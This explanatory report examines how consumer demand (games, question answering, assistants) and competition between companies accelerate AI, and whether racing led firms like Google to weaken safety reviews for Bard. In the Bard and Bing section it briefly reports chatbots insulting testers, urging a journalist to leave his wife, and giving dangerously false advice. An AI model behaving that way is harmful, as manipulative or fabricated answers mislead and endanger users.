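# How demand for games, question answering and personal AI assistants speeds up AI development, and what competition does to safety

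## What does it mean to say that products and competition accelerate AI?

Demand from customers and competition between companies are two common explanations for the speed of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta, and xAI (also called SpaceXAI), train the largest AI models and sell access to them. Companies that train their own large models are called AI developers. They earn money when people pay for what their models do, such as making a game more convincing, answering a question directly, or handling someone's email and bookings. They also watch their competitors, any of which may release the next product first.

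People who worry about this often conflate the claim that commerce and competition make AI arrive sooner with the claim that they make it less safe, because a company in a hurry may test less. Either claim could be true without the other. A developer might release models sooner because it bought more chips and hired more engineers, and still test each one as thoroughly as before. Another might drop its tests to save money and release its models no sooner.

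### How developers make and sell a large model

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The model makes predictions about a large body of text, images or other data, and software measures the errors and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Inference means running the trained model to serve users. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) compare training to development and inference to production in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, their paper on Google's first AI chip. A developer pays for training before it has anything to sell, and pays for inference each time a customer makes a request.

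Many businesses pay for AI by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes, while individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, costs $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million tokens written (OpenAI, *Building abundant intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI also earns money from advertising and from other companies that build its models into their own software, according to its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*.

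Training and inference both consume compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and to a large extent they consume the same compute. Anthropic describes its own as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in the prospectus that it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes. The company adds that its customers want more than it can supply. A chip that is busy answering a customer is therefore not running an experiment, and a customer whom the company turns away is income that might have paid for more chips. (The sharing has limits. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its most advanced models on premium hardware and moves high-volume customer work to cheaper machines.)

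Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between serving customers and other uses of its compute. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went to training, research and its own use of Claude. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI. Most of the research share goes to experiments, and little goes to the final training run that produces a finished model. This is because companies working on the most capable models have many plausible ideas and, as Epoch AI points out, must spend heavily to learn which of them work.

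### Demand pull and technology push

Economists have argued about where innovation comes from since at least the 1960s. Their two standard answers are demand pull, in which innovation happens because buyers will pay for the result, and technology push, in which it happens because a discovery has made it possible, whether or not buyers asked for it.

Google's first AI chip is a good case of demand pull, because a forecast of product use prompted the company to build it. From 2006 onwards, Google's engineers discussed putting special hardware in its data centres, but concluded that the few programs able to use it could run almost for free on spare capacity. In 2013, they calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising the speech, Google would have to double its data centres. The company started a high-priority project and, within 15 months,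 had designed, built and installed the tensor processing unit, or TPU. Jouppi and colleagues measured it as 15 to 30 times faster at inference, on average, than the processors of its day. The hardware then served other purposes. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, ran on the first TPUs, and Anthropic, which competes with Google, now rents later versions.

ChatGPT is closer to technology push. No customer had ordered it; OpenAI launched it as a research preview to see what would happen if the public could use its latest model, and Friar writes that people adopted it on a scale no one had predicted. Pull came afterwards, when users wanted something more capable and reliable and OpenAI began to sell subscriptions. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, recounts a 1984 study by Walsh that describes a similar sequence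 in the chemical industry, where breakthroughs created markets and the markets then led to smaller improvements. Pure push and pure pull are best treated as the extremes of an interaction between what technology can do and what people need, which is also the view in Open University's *5.5 Third-generation innovation*.

Evidence from other industries gives some reason to doubt that demand pull is the stronger of the two. In 1979, David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg reviewed the research supporting demand pull and found it weak. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, the studies had defined demand too broadly, left out basic research, and often examined the spread of inventions when they were meant to examine invention. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand was necessary but denied that it was sufficient.

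Hötte tested whether market growth leads to more patents (demand pull) and whether a surge of patenting leads to market growth (technology push) in 307 US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012. She linked the industries by the goods they bought from one another and by the patents they cited. She found evidence of technology push but none of demand pull. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because her data cover only manufacturing and patents are a poor record of how a technology spreads and is used. Earlier studies had also produced conflicting results, and in 1988 Jaffe could not separate the two effects when explaining productivity growth.

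### What people expected in 2011 and 2012

The idea that commerce and competition would speed up AI is older than the products that now make it plausible. In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a computer scientist and co-founder of DeepMind, whether people were aware enough of the risks from AI. He said they were not, but called awareness a double-edged sword. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he said, there might be a risk of an arms race "if large companies and/or governments start to secretly panic", which he thought would probably be bad. Legg gave even odds that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. He gave no date or probability for an arms race, and the trigger he described was fear rather than customer demand.

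A year later Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also considered demand from customers. Their essay *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) lists developments that might slow or speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Those that might speed it up include faster hardware, better algorithms, larger data sets and, as separate entries, "economic incentive" and "first-mover incentives". The economic incentive was that, as programs matched people at more tasks, they expected demand to grow for machines that could replace workers more cheaply and reliably. As for first-mover incentives, they expected that once AI looked within reach, governments and companies would see a great advantage in building it first and might spend heavily to do so, perhaps setting off an arms race.

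All of this was conjecture at the time, because no company was selling a general-purpose AI model to the public. Nobody could observe what customers would pay for, how much of the money would reach research, or how a developer would behave with a rival close behind. Muehlhauser and Salamon were also thinking mainly of labour. Games, search and personal assistants extend the economic incentive they described to things that people buy for themselves. Much of the rivalry has turned out to be public, unlike Legg's secret panic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) interprets the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

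### From a product to a faster pace

The claim that products accelerate AI is really a chain of four claims:

1. People want a product that AI makes possible or makes better.
2. Sales of that product, or the hope of sales, bring in money.
3. The money buys research: chips, experiments and staff.
4. The research brings a given capability sooner than it would otherwise have come.

Friar describes almost the same chain from inside OpenAI and calls it a flywheel: compute powers research, research improves products, products attract users, and revenue pays for more compute. As evidence, she notes that the company's compute and revenue each roughly tripled every year from 2023 to 2025. This doesn't show whether compute drove revenue or revenue drove compute, and Friar herself argues that more compute would have brought in customers faster. She was also making the case for OpenAI's business model.

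The chain from customer demand to faster AI development fails if any link breaks. The first link could break because customers may want a cheaper or faster model, or better software around the one they have, rather than a more capable model. In its July 2026 essay, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a public set of puzzle tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after engineers changed how the surrounding system kept track of earlier reasoning, without changing the model.

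The second link includes "the hope of sales" because expected sales can attract funding for research before actual sales can cover it. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025 against revenue of $27 million, according to figures that Epoch AI took from the company's share prospectus. Investors covered the difference because they expected a market. In the standard economic account, rising expectations about future demand make a successful innovation worth more, and so make research more attractive. Nemet (2009) checked that account against wind power in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change*, and found that filings of the most highly cited patents fell steeply just as demand was creating a multi-billion-dollar market. In that case, the last link in the chain failed because important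 inventions did not follow the money.

The third link looks stronger for AI, at least for chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total supply has grown. Some of the new chips will go to serving customers, and only the rest can speed up research. The fourth link is the hardest to check because it depends on a comparison with a world in which the product did not sell. Products can also help research without bringing in money. OpenAI writes that seeing where customers run into difficulty helps shape its research, and the same would be true of users who pay nothing.

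Rivalry is a separate force from demand, and either can exist without the other. A company with a billion eager customers and no competitors could sell the same model for years. Two governments racing to build a military system would be rivals even though they had no customers. AI developers face both forces at once, which makes the effects hard to separate in practice, but rivalry enters the chain at different places. At the second link, it can make investors more willing to invest because they fear backing the loser. At the third, it can lead a company to spend on research that its present customers have not asked for. It also affects when companies release their models.

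Competition puts more pressure on AI companies when their leads are short. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. A company with so small a lead can hardly rely on a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that it must keep improving its models or do better at something else, such as integrating them into other software. However, faster releases do not necessarily bring more capability at each step. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that OpenAI could have put more time and compute into GPT-5 and probably chose not to because of market pressure. This is an outside inference about the company's motives, but if it is right, competition led OpenAI to release the model earlier and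 with a smaller final training run.

AI companies can also benefit from a rival's success. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power and resell Claude while also competing with it, according to a Hindustan Times report on the prospectus.

### How to recognise a safety shortcut

Formal models of races offer reasons why a company under pressure might spend less on safety. To find out whether companies have done so, an observer first has to define a safety shortcut. A company takes one when it shortens, skips or weakens safety testing, review, disclosure or protection in order to release sooner or spend less. To blame a shortcut on competition, the observer has to establish three things.

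For competition to have weakened a company's safety practices, the company must have lowered a standard that it had promised in writing or previously followed. It might give testers less time, skip an evaluation, or delay publishing the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, tests and known risks. The company must also have had a competitive reason to lower the standard, such as a rival's launch or the loss of customers, and it must be true that the company would have kept the standard without that pressure.

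Suppose a developer normally gives outside testers six weeks with a new model, but allows only two after a rival announces a launch date. This may be a shortcut. But if the safety team had already decided that two weeks were enough, because most of the testing was now automated, the rival's announcement made no difference and the third condition fails. Outsiders can seldom tell which happened from the dates alone. They need internal messages, staff testimony, or a record of what the company did when no rival was close.

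Two items from Anthropic's prospectus show how the test applies to real cases. In the first, the company delayed training a powerful model over security concerns while demand for Claude was growing, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It held back despite commercial pressure, though the account comes from Anthropic itself, in a document meant to attract investors. In the second, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does the same. The reason for that condition is clearly competitive. But declining to take on a new precaution lowers no existing standard, so it is not a shortcut under the definition, which leaves out standards that were low from the start, even if the result for the public is much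 the same.

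## Did the demand for better games push AI forward?

Games have the longest record of the consumer products that people credit with speeding up AI. Players' demand for better graphics mattered a great deal, because the chips that drew those graphics turned out to suit AI. Players may also have wanted cleverer opponents and characters, which would have given studios a reason to build better AI, but this demand mattered much less. Researchers also used games to train and test their systems, though this had little to do with what players would pay for.

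### From graphics cards to AlexNet

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that calculates the picture on a screen. Most 3D games build their worlds out of triangles. To show a scene from a new angle, the chip multiplies the position of every triangle corner by the same small grid of numbers, called a matrix. It then works out a colour for each of about two million pixels, dozens of times a second. One pixel's colour rarely depends on its neighbour's, so the chip can calculate many at once. A GPU therefore has hundreds or thousands of simple arithmetic units, whereas an ordinary processor has a few complex ones that are better at long chains of steps.

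Neural networks need much the same arithmetic. In a typical layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

y_j = f(w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_jn·x_n + b_j)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights that training adjusts, b_j is a constant, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For the whole layer this becomes y = f(Wx + b), where the matrix W holds all the weights. No output depends on another output in the same layer, so a GPU can calculate them together. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes about 16.8 million multiplications for one image. Training also runs similar multiplications backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change, and repeats the whole process for every image.

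Programmers could not easily use GPUs for other work at first, because they had to express a calculation as a drawing task. In 2007 NVIDIA, which made its name selling GPUs for games, released CUDA, a programming system that let them write more ordinary programs for the chips. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history published by the Computer History Museum, credits the company with leading the effort to open GPUs to uses beyond graphics. Players paid for much of the business that produced CUDA, though few of them had any use for it. Because they bought so many cards, a student could afford one.

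By the late 2000s, Geoffrey Hinton's students at the University of Toronto were training networks on GPUs to recognise speech and images. In 2011 DanNet, another GPU-trained network, from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests, but the data sets were too small to persuade many people. That year one of Hinton's students, Ilya Sutskever, persuaded another, Alex Krizhevsky, to try ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code for a smaller data set. He extended it to run on several GPUs and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. The computer had two NVIDIA GTX 580s, gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network was too big for one card, so he split it across both.

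*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the resulting network, later named AlexNet, which had 60 million weights and sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. According to Hsu, the best systems had improved only marginally in the contest's first two years, and the share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks rose from almost none before AlexNet to almost all after it.

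Besides gaming GPUs, AlexNet needed ImageNet, a set of pictures that Fei-Fei Li's team at Stanford had collected from the web and paid gig workers to label, and a training method that researchers had worked out by the 1980s. Hsu concludes that the data, the networks and the GPUs each needed the others. Without gaming cards, researchers would still have had other hardware. In 2012 Google trained an image network on about 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Three years later the computer scientist Toby Walsh wrote, in the World Economic Forum's *Why machines playing computer games is so significant*, that deep networks took thousands of processors and that nobody could train them at home, although Krizhevsky already had. Deep learning would probably have been possible without gaming, but gaming made it cheap enough for two students and their supervisor. That almost certainly brought it forward,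 though nobody can say by how many years.

This differs from the route in which a product funds research that produces a more capable model. The buyers wanted graphics, and the benefit to AI was a by-product that hardly any of them had in mind.

### Why game opponents stayed simple

In the games industry, "AI" has long meant whatever controls the characters that the player doesn't, and for decades that was mostly hand-written rules. In *Pac-Man* (1980), one ghost heads for the player's position and another for a point slightly ahead of it. Later studios used finite-state machines, in which a character is always in one of a few states and fixed events move it between them. For example, a guard patrols until he hears a noise, then searches. He attacks if he sees the player and goes back to patrolling if he finds nobody.

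Rules of this kind take almost no computing time. That mattered because a game that draws 60 frames a second has less than 17 milliseconds for each frame, which must also cover the physics, the sound and the rest of the game world. The rules are also easy to test. If the guard walks into a wall, a programmer can find the faulty rule and change it. A trained network has no single rule to fix, and it may behave strangely in situations nobody tested before release.

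Studios also often don't want an opponent that plays as well as possible. A computer-controlled rifleman could hit the player with every shot, since the program has the player's exact position. Designers therefore make him miss, shout before he moves, and take turns attacking with his companions. Some racing games slow the computer's cars when they get too far ahead. Most players want a contest they can win after some effort, and those who want a harder one can usually play against other people online.

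Sony's researchers trained a driving agent for *Gran Turismo*, GT Sophy, that beat some of the game's best human drivers in 2021. When Sony brought the agent to ordinary players in 2023, it offered versions at several levels of difficulty, because most customers would have had no chance against the strongest one. The technology was already better than most of them wanted. Demand for better game opponents mostly didn't drive AI research, because most customers didn't want stronger ones.

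### Atari and Dota 2 as test environments

Researchers like games mainly as a way to train and test AI, not as entertainment. A game's score is a clear measure of whether the system has improved. The game can also run faster than real time and restart millions of times, and losing does no harm.

DeepMind's best-known early work used Atari games that were already decades old. In a paper published in *Nature* in 2015, its researchers described a network that learned to play from only the pixels on the screen and the score. As the World Economic Forum's article points out, nobody told it about bats or balls. For each possible joystick action, the network estimated how many points would eventually follow. After each move, training pushed that estimate towards a better-informed one:

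target = r + γ · (highest estimate for the next screen)

Here r is the reward just received, based on the change in score, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes points further in the future count for less. The system usually chose the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally chose one at random to discover moves it had not tried.

DeepMind scored the system on 49 games against a professional human tester. It set random play at 0 and the tester's result at 100:

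normalised score = 100 × (system − random) ÷ (human − random)

The system reached 75 or more on 29 of the games. It scored about zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of moves before earning any points, so random attempts almost never gave it anything to learn from. It also learned each game separately, so although one design could master many games, no single trained network had mastered them all.

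Investors, not customers, paid for this work until early 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for a reported £500 million. Walsh writes that results like these inspired the purchase. He expected deep learning to appear in search results and phone assistants, so the commercial hopes were for products other than games.

*Dota 2* was a harder test. Two teams of five players control heroes who fight over a map and try to destroy the other side's base, in matches that often last more than half an hour. In April 2019, OpenAI's system played OG, the reigning world champions, in San Francisco. It won the best-of-three match, narrowly in the first game and easily in the second (Vanian, 2019, *Why Video Games Are Key to Better A.I.*). The system had learned mainly by playing against itself for ten months. OpenAI rewarded it for winning and, in smaller amounts, for intermediate gains such as collecting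 gold or destroying towers.

The conditions helped the system somewhat. It received the state of the game as numbers through a software connection, so it did not have to interpret a screen, and both sides had to choose from 17 heroes, while the full game had more than a hundred. An earlier version had lost to professional teams in August 2018. After the OG match, OpenAI let the public play against the system, and it won more than 99% of over 7,000 games. It was certainly strong at this restricted version of *Dota 2*, but these results are weaker evidence of how well it would play the full game.

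OpenAI would not say how much the training cost. At the time it was a non-profit whose backers included Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman. No player paid for the system, though Vanian notes that the match also served to promote the organisation. OpenAI had just set up a company to make fundraising easier, and its co-founder Greg Brockman told Vanian that it would need to raise billions of dollars. Research like this increasingly needed money that games were not going to provide.

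The research did influence later AI. Brockman connected the *Dota 2* work with a robotic hand that could grip objects of different sizes. More importantly, OpenAI used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to tune the first version of ChatGPT to people's ratings of its answers. Players can claim a small share of the credit, because their money paid for the rich, well-tested world in which OpenAI trained its system. But they were paying for entertainment, and would have done so even if no researcher had ever used the game.

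### Generated worlds, talking characters and game footage

Since 2024, some AI models have generated playable worlds without the usual game code to record where the walls are or how many enemies remain. Such a model predicts the next frame from the most recent frames and the player's latest button press, and repeats this many times a second.

In April 2025, Microsoft released a browser demonstration of this kind based on the 1997 shooter *Quake II*. The model kept less than a second of play in memory, so an enemy could vanish when the player looked away, and many players disliked it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which followed in August, could create a world from a written description and keep it fairly consistent for a few minutes. Google presented it largely as a place to train other AI systems. In January 2026, Google opened a version to US subscribers on its most expensive AI plan, with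 worlds that lasted a minute, and shares in several games companies fell sharply. Investors evidently thought such models might one day compete with ordinary games, but their reaction is not evidence that players were already paying for them as games.

Game developers have also begun using language models to generate characters' speech. In May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who could answer players aloud, using a Google model for the words and another company's software for the voice. Many players talked to him, and they got him to swear almost immediately. Epic quickly fixed this. An American actors' union filed a complaint over the use of AI for the voice. The character's popularity showed that players were curious, but it is weak evidence of what anyone would pay for him, because *Fortnite* is free to play and earns its money in other ways.

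A talking character also costs money to run, unlike a scripted one, because each reply uses inference. A studio that sells a game once may have to keep paying for conversations years later. One solution is to run a smaller model on the player's graphics card. NVIDIA (2026), which has an interest in this approach, reports making language models run up to 35% faster on such hardware. Cheaper small models would help studios, but demand for them would not necessarily fund more capable large models.

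Game footage has attracted more obvious investment. In October 2025, General Intuition raised about $134 million. The company grew out of Medal, an app for recording and sharing gameplay clips, which are useful training data because they show how people move through a space and react to what they see. Its plans include drones and robots as well as games. The following month, Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, which combined a language model with training on recordings of people playing so that it could follow instructions in several commercial games. Google also described it as a step towards useful robots. In both cases, the backers hope to reach markets much larger than games.

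Game developers have become less enthusiastic about generative AI. In the Game Developers Conference's industry survey, published in January 2026, 52% of respondents said it was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30% a year earlier. Many developers fear for their jobs, and players may feel differently. But a studio has less reason to spend on AI when it expects its own staff to object.

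Graphics is still the use of AI that players most clearly pay for. NVIDIA's DLSS software uses neural networks to fill in pixels, and sometimes whole frames, that the graphics card has not drawn in the usual way, so a game looks sharper or runs more smoothly. In its results for the quarter to April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a new version and previewed another, which it called its most significant graphics breakthrough since 2018. Demand from players does drive this work, but it mostly drives the development of small, specialised networks that have to finish within a few milliseconds. It is hard to see how these would bring a better general-purpose model much sooner.

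### What NVIDIA's sales show

NVIDIA sells chips to both players and AI developers, so its revenue roughly shows how the importance of each market has changed. In the quarter to January 2016, it earned $810 million from gaming and $97 million from data centres, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Reports Q4 2017 And Fiscal 2017 Results*. Gaming supplied about 58% of that quarter's total revenue, which was $1.40 billion (NVIDIA, 2016). Ten years later, gaming revenue was between four and five times as high, and data-centre revenue more than 600 times.

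| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Data centres | Everything else | Gaming alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2016 | $1.40bn | $0.10bn | $1.30bn | $0.81bn |
| January 2017 | $2.17bn | $0.30bn | $1.88bn | $1.35bn |
| January 2026 | $68.1bn | $62.3bn | $5.8bn | $3.7bn |
| July 2026 | $96.2bn | $89.0bn | $7.2bn | not reported |
| October 2026 | $115.8bn | $107.6bn | $8.2bn | not reported |

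The last column stops because NVIDIA no longer reports gaming revenue separately. Since the quarter ending April 2026, it has grouped everything outside data centres as Edge Computing, which covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and some telecoms equipment. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) compared eight quarters that NVIDIA had reported under both the old and new categories, and confirmed that Edge Computing equals the sum of the old gaming, professional graphics, automotive and remaining lines.

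The $7.2 billion that NVIDIA (2026) reported for Edge Computing in the quarter to July is therefore an upper limit on gaming revenue, and the true figure is probably well below it. Data centres brought in the other $89.0 billion, or about 92.5% of the total. Their share rose slightly to 93% in the October quarter, when NVIDIA more than doubled its total revenue from a year earlier. Even the old gaming figure overstated what people spent to play games, because some people buy gaming cards to run AI models at home.

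NVIDIA's gaming revenue rose 41% to a record $16.0 billion in the year to January 2026, the last year for which the company published the figure. But NVIDIA spent $18.5 billion on research and development that year, more than its entire gaming revenue, even before the expense of making the cards. In 2016, a fall in demand from players would have threatened NVIDIA's ability to develop its next chips. Today, data centre spending would probably fund that work without them. This evidence suggests that games pushed AI forward mainly at an earlier stage. They still fund better graphics and supply useful training data, but they no longer determine how fast the hardware for large models improves.

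Players' money once helped to make AI hardware cheap, but the gaming and AI markets may now have begun to compete. In comments quoted by the hardware site Wccftech, NVIDIA said that high prices for memory and complete systems were holding back consumer demand for PCs in early 2026, while workstation sales were strong. AI data centres also need large amounts of memory, so demand for AI is probably helping to make gaming hardware expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that by October NVIDIA had promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier. NVIDIA attributed most of the increase to long-term memory contracts.

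## How did the demand for direct answers start the present race?

For most of their history, search engines responded to questions with links to pages that might contain the answer. Someone asking how long to boil an egg at high altitude got ten links, chose one and read until they found the answer. By the early 2020s, many people disliked what they found on those pages. A feature that Administrata reposted describes how poorly researched lists and product reviews took prominent places in the results, and advertising money, from more useful sites whose owners knew less about how to rank well.

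Google knew that people wanted answers, and since 2014 its Featured Snippets had quoted a passage from a web page above the links. The product manager who launched them writes in *Chatbots make Search interesting again* that they were probably the closest thing to a chatbot Google had released. But a snippet couldn't combine several pages or take a follow-up question. The same essay explains that most of Google's revenue comes from a tiny fraction of searches, and that Google works on the rest largely to keep people in the habit of using it. A product that answered questions better could therefore take many searches from Google without taking much of its revenue, at least until people lost the habit of using Google.

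### Watson and language models

IBM built a machine that gave direct answers more than a decade before ChatGPT. In February 2011, its Watson system beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson handled each clue in four steps:

1. It analysed the wording to work out what kind of answer the clue called for, such as a person, a city or a year.
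2. It searched a stored library of documents, with no internet connection, and collected many possible answers.
3. Separate scoring programs checked the evidence for each one, for example whether the dates fitted.
4. A statistical model trained on old clues combined the scores into a level of confidence, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if its best answer scored high enough.

The last step worked even when the answer was wrong. In one final round, where every contestant has to respond, Watson named Toronto as a US city, but it had bet only $947 because its confidence was low.

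Quiz clues have short answers that somebody can mark right or wrong, but people also ask for explanations, advice and comparisons. To move Watson into a new field, specialists had to supply new documents and training questions and often adjust the scoring. IBM tried hardest in medicine, where a cancer centre in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project before shelving it. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell its health data business.

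A language model needs much less of this preparation. It predicts the next token from the ones before it, and a single trained model can explain a tax rule, write a letter or fix a program. However, a basic language model doesn't look anything up and has no equivalent of Watson's buzzer. When it lacks the information, it often makes up a plausible answer, which is known as hallucination. In 2023, Elizabeth Reid, then Google's vice president of search, compared this to a child who feels obliged to answer and makes something up. Developers later reduced the problem through grounding, a version of Watson's second step in which the model searches for documents before it answers.

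### Google's chatbot before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot nearly three years before OpenAI released one. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, traces the chatbot, Meena, to a side project by an engineer, Daniel De Freitas. Google described Meena in a research paper in 2020. The team wanted to release it, even in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a former product manager, Gaurav Nemade.

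Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer design behind modern language models, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. He and De Freitas tried to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. Executives allowed experiments but no public demonstration. Both men left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company. (Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought them back.) In August 2022, Google began letting small groups of outsiders try LaMDA on a few restricted tasks.

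Google explained that a research prototype is a long way from a reliable product, and that it had to be more careful than a start-up. Fox Business reports that its executives also feared public mistakes would damage Google's reputation and its search advertising, which supplied most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. They had seen Microsoft withdraw its Tay chatbot in 2016 after users prompted it to produce racist replies.

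### From ChatGPT to Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Rivalry probably influenced even this first launch. Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported two months later that OpenAI's managers had told staff to prepare a chatbot quickly with an older model because they feared another company would release one before their next model, GPT-4, was ready.

By early 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. It also made things up, and the programmers' site Stack Overflow banned its answers within a week of its release because so many were wrong. In March 2023, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked the service soon afterwards.

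At first, Google's managers defended their caution. In December 2022, Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff that the company had more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. But management soon declared a "code red", an internal emergency, according to *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 21 December 2022). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, moved teams from other work to AI products. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google then proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing possible harms, and that Meta employees were urging their company to approve AI products faster.

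Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Both companies' demonstrations contained factual errors. Google's advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. On 8 February, after news of the mistake spread, shares in Google's parent company fell nearly 8%, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Investors may have been reacting to the error, worrying that Microsoft had got ahead, or both.

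Bing's problems became more obvious once people could hold long conversations with it. It insulted some testers, and it told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft called the product a work in progress and, within days, limited conversations to five exchanges.

Google's own staff had already found serious faults in Bard. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, reports that when Google asked employees to test Bard, one called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third thought its scuba-diving answers could kill someone. In February, an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

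In March, two Google reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed that recommendation and played down the risks, people familiar with the process told The New York Times (carried by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*). Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Gennai disputed this account. She said reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes and added risks to their document. She told Bloomberg that senior leaders then chose a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some Google employees thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

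Pichai said in 2025 that without ChatGPT's arrival, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", because the product still had many problems, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. He was guessing and has a reputation to protect, but his estimate suggests that the race first sped up the release of technology that already existed. The effect on research came next, when Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023, which Pichai said would significantly speed up its progress.

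### Were the launches safety shortcuts?

Competition is to blame for a safety shortcut only if the company lowered its own standard, had a competitive reason to do so, and would otherwise have kept it.

Bard comes close to meeting all three conditions. Google had refused to release earlier chatbots because they fell short of its principles. In December 2022, Gennai told her team that products would still have to fully meet the standard for child safety, but that on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" instead of 99. The competitive reason is also clear. She recalled Google's top lawyer telling executives that AI releases were "the company priority" and asking them to go along with it.

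The third condition depends on what Google would have done if ChatGPT had not appeared. Its earlier refusals, and Pichai's remark about launching later, suggest that it would have waited. However, Insurance Journal reports that most ethics reviews were voluntary, so the standard was looser than Google's public principles implied. The company also said that LaMDA had improved since the first refusals. Competition probably led Google to release Bard with less protection than it would otherwise have required. The evidence is unusually good because staff leaked the relevant documents and executives later discussed their reasons.

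The case against Microsoft is less clear. Five current and former employees said that it did not consistently enforce its responsible AI policies. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that worrying now about faults the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error", because the first company into a new market could win by a matter of weeks. But he wrote this in March 2023, after Bing's launch, so the email is evidence of an attitude inside the company, not of why it launched Bing. Microsoft laid off the rest of one of its ethics teams that month, but it had moved most of the members to other groups in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Chief executive Satya Nadella had also decided in the summer of 2022 to put the technology into Microsoft's products. ChatGPT's success cannot have caused these earlier decisions, although a wish to overtake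 Google may have. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that the company remained committed to it.

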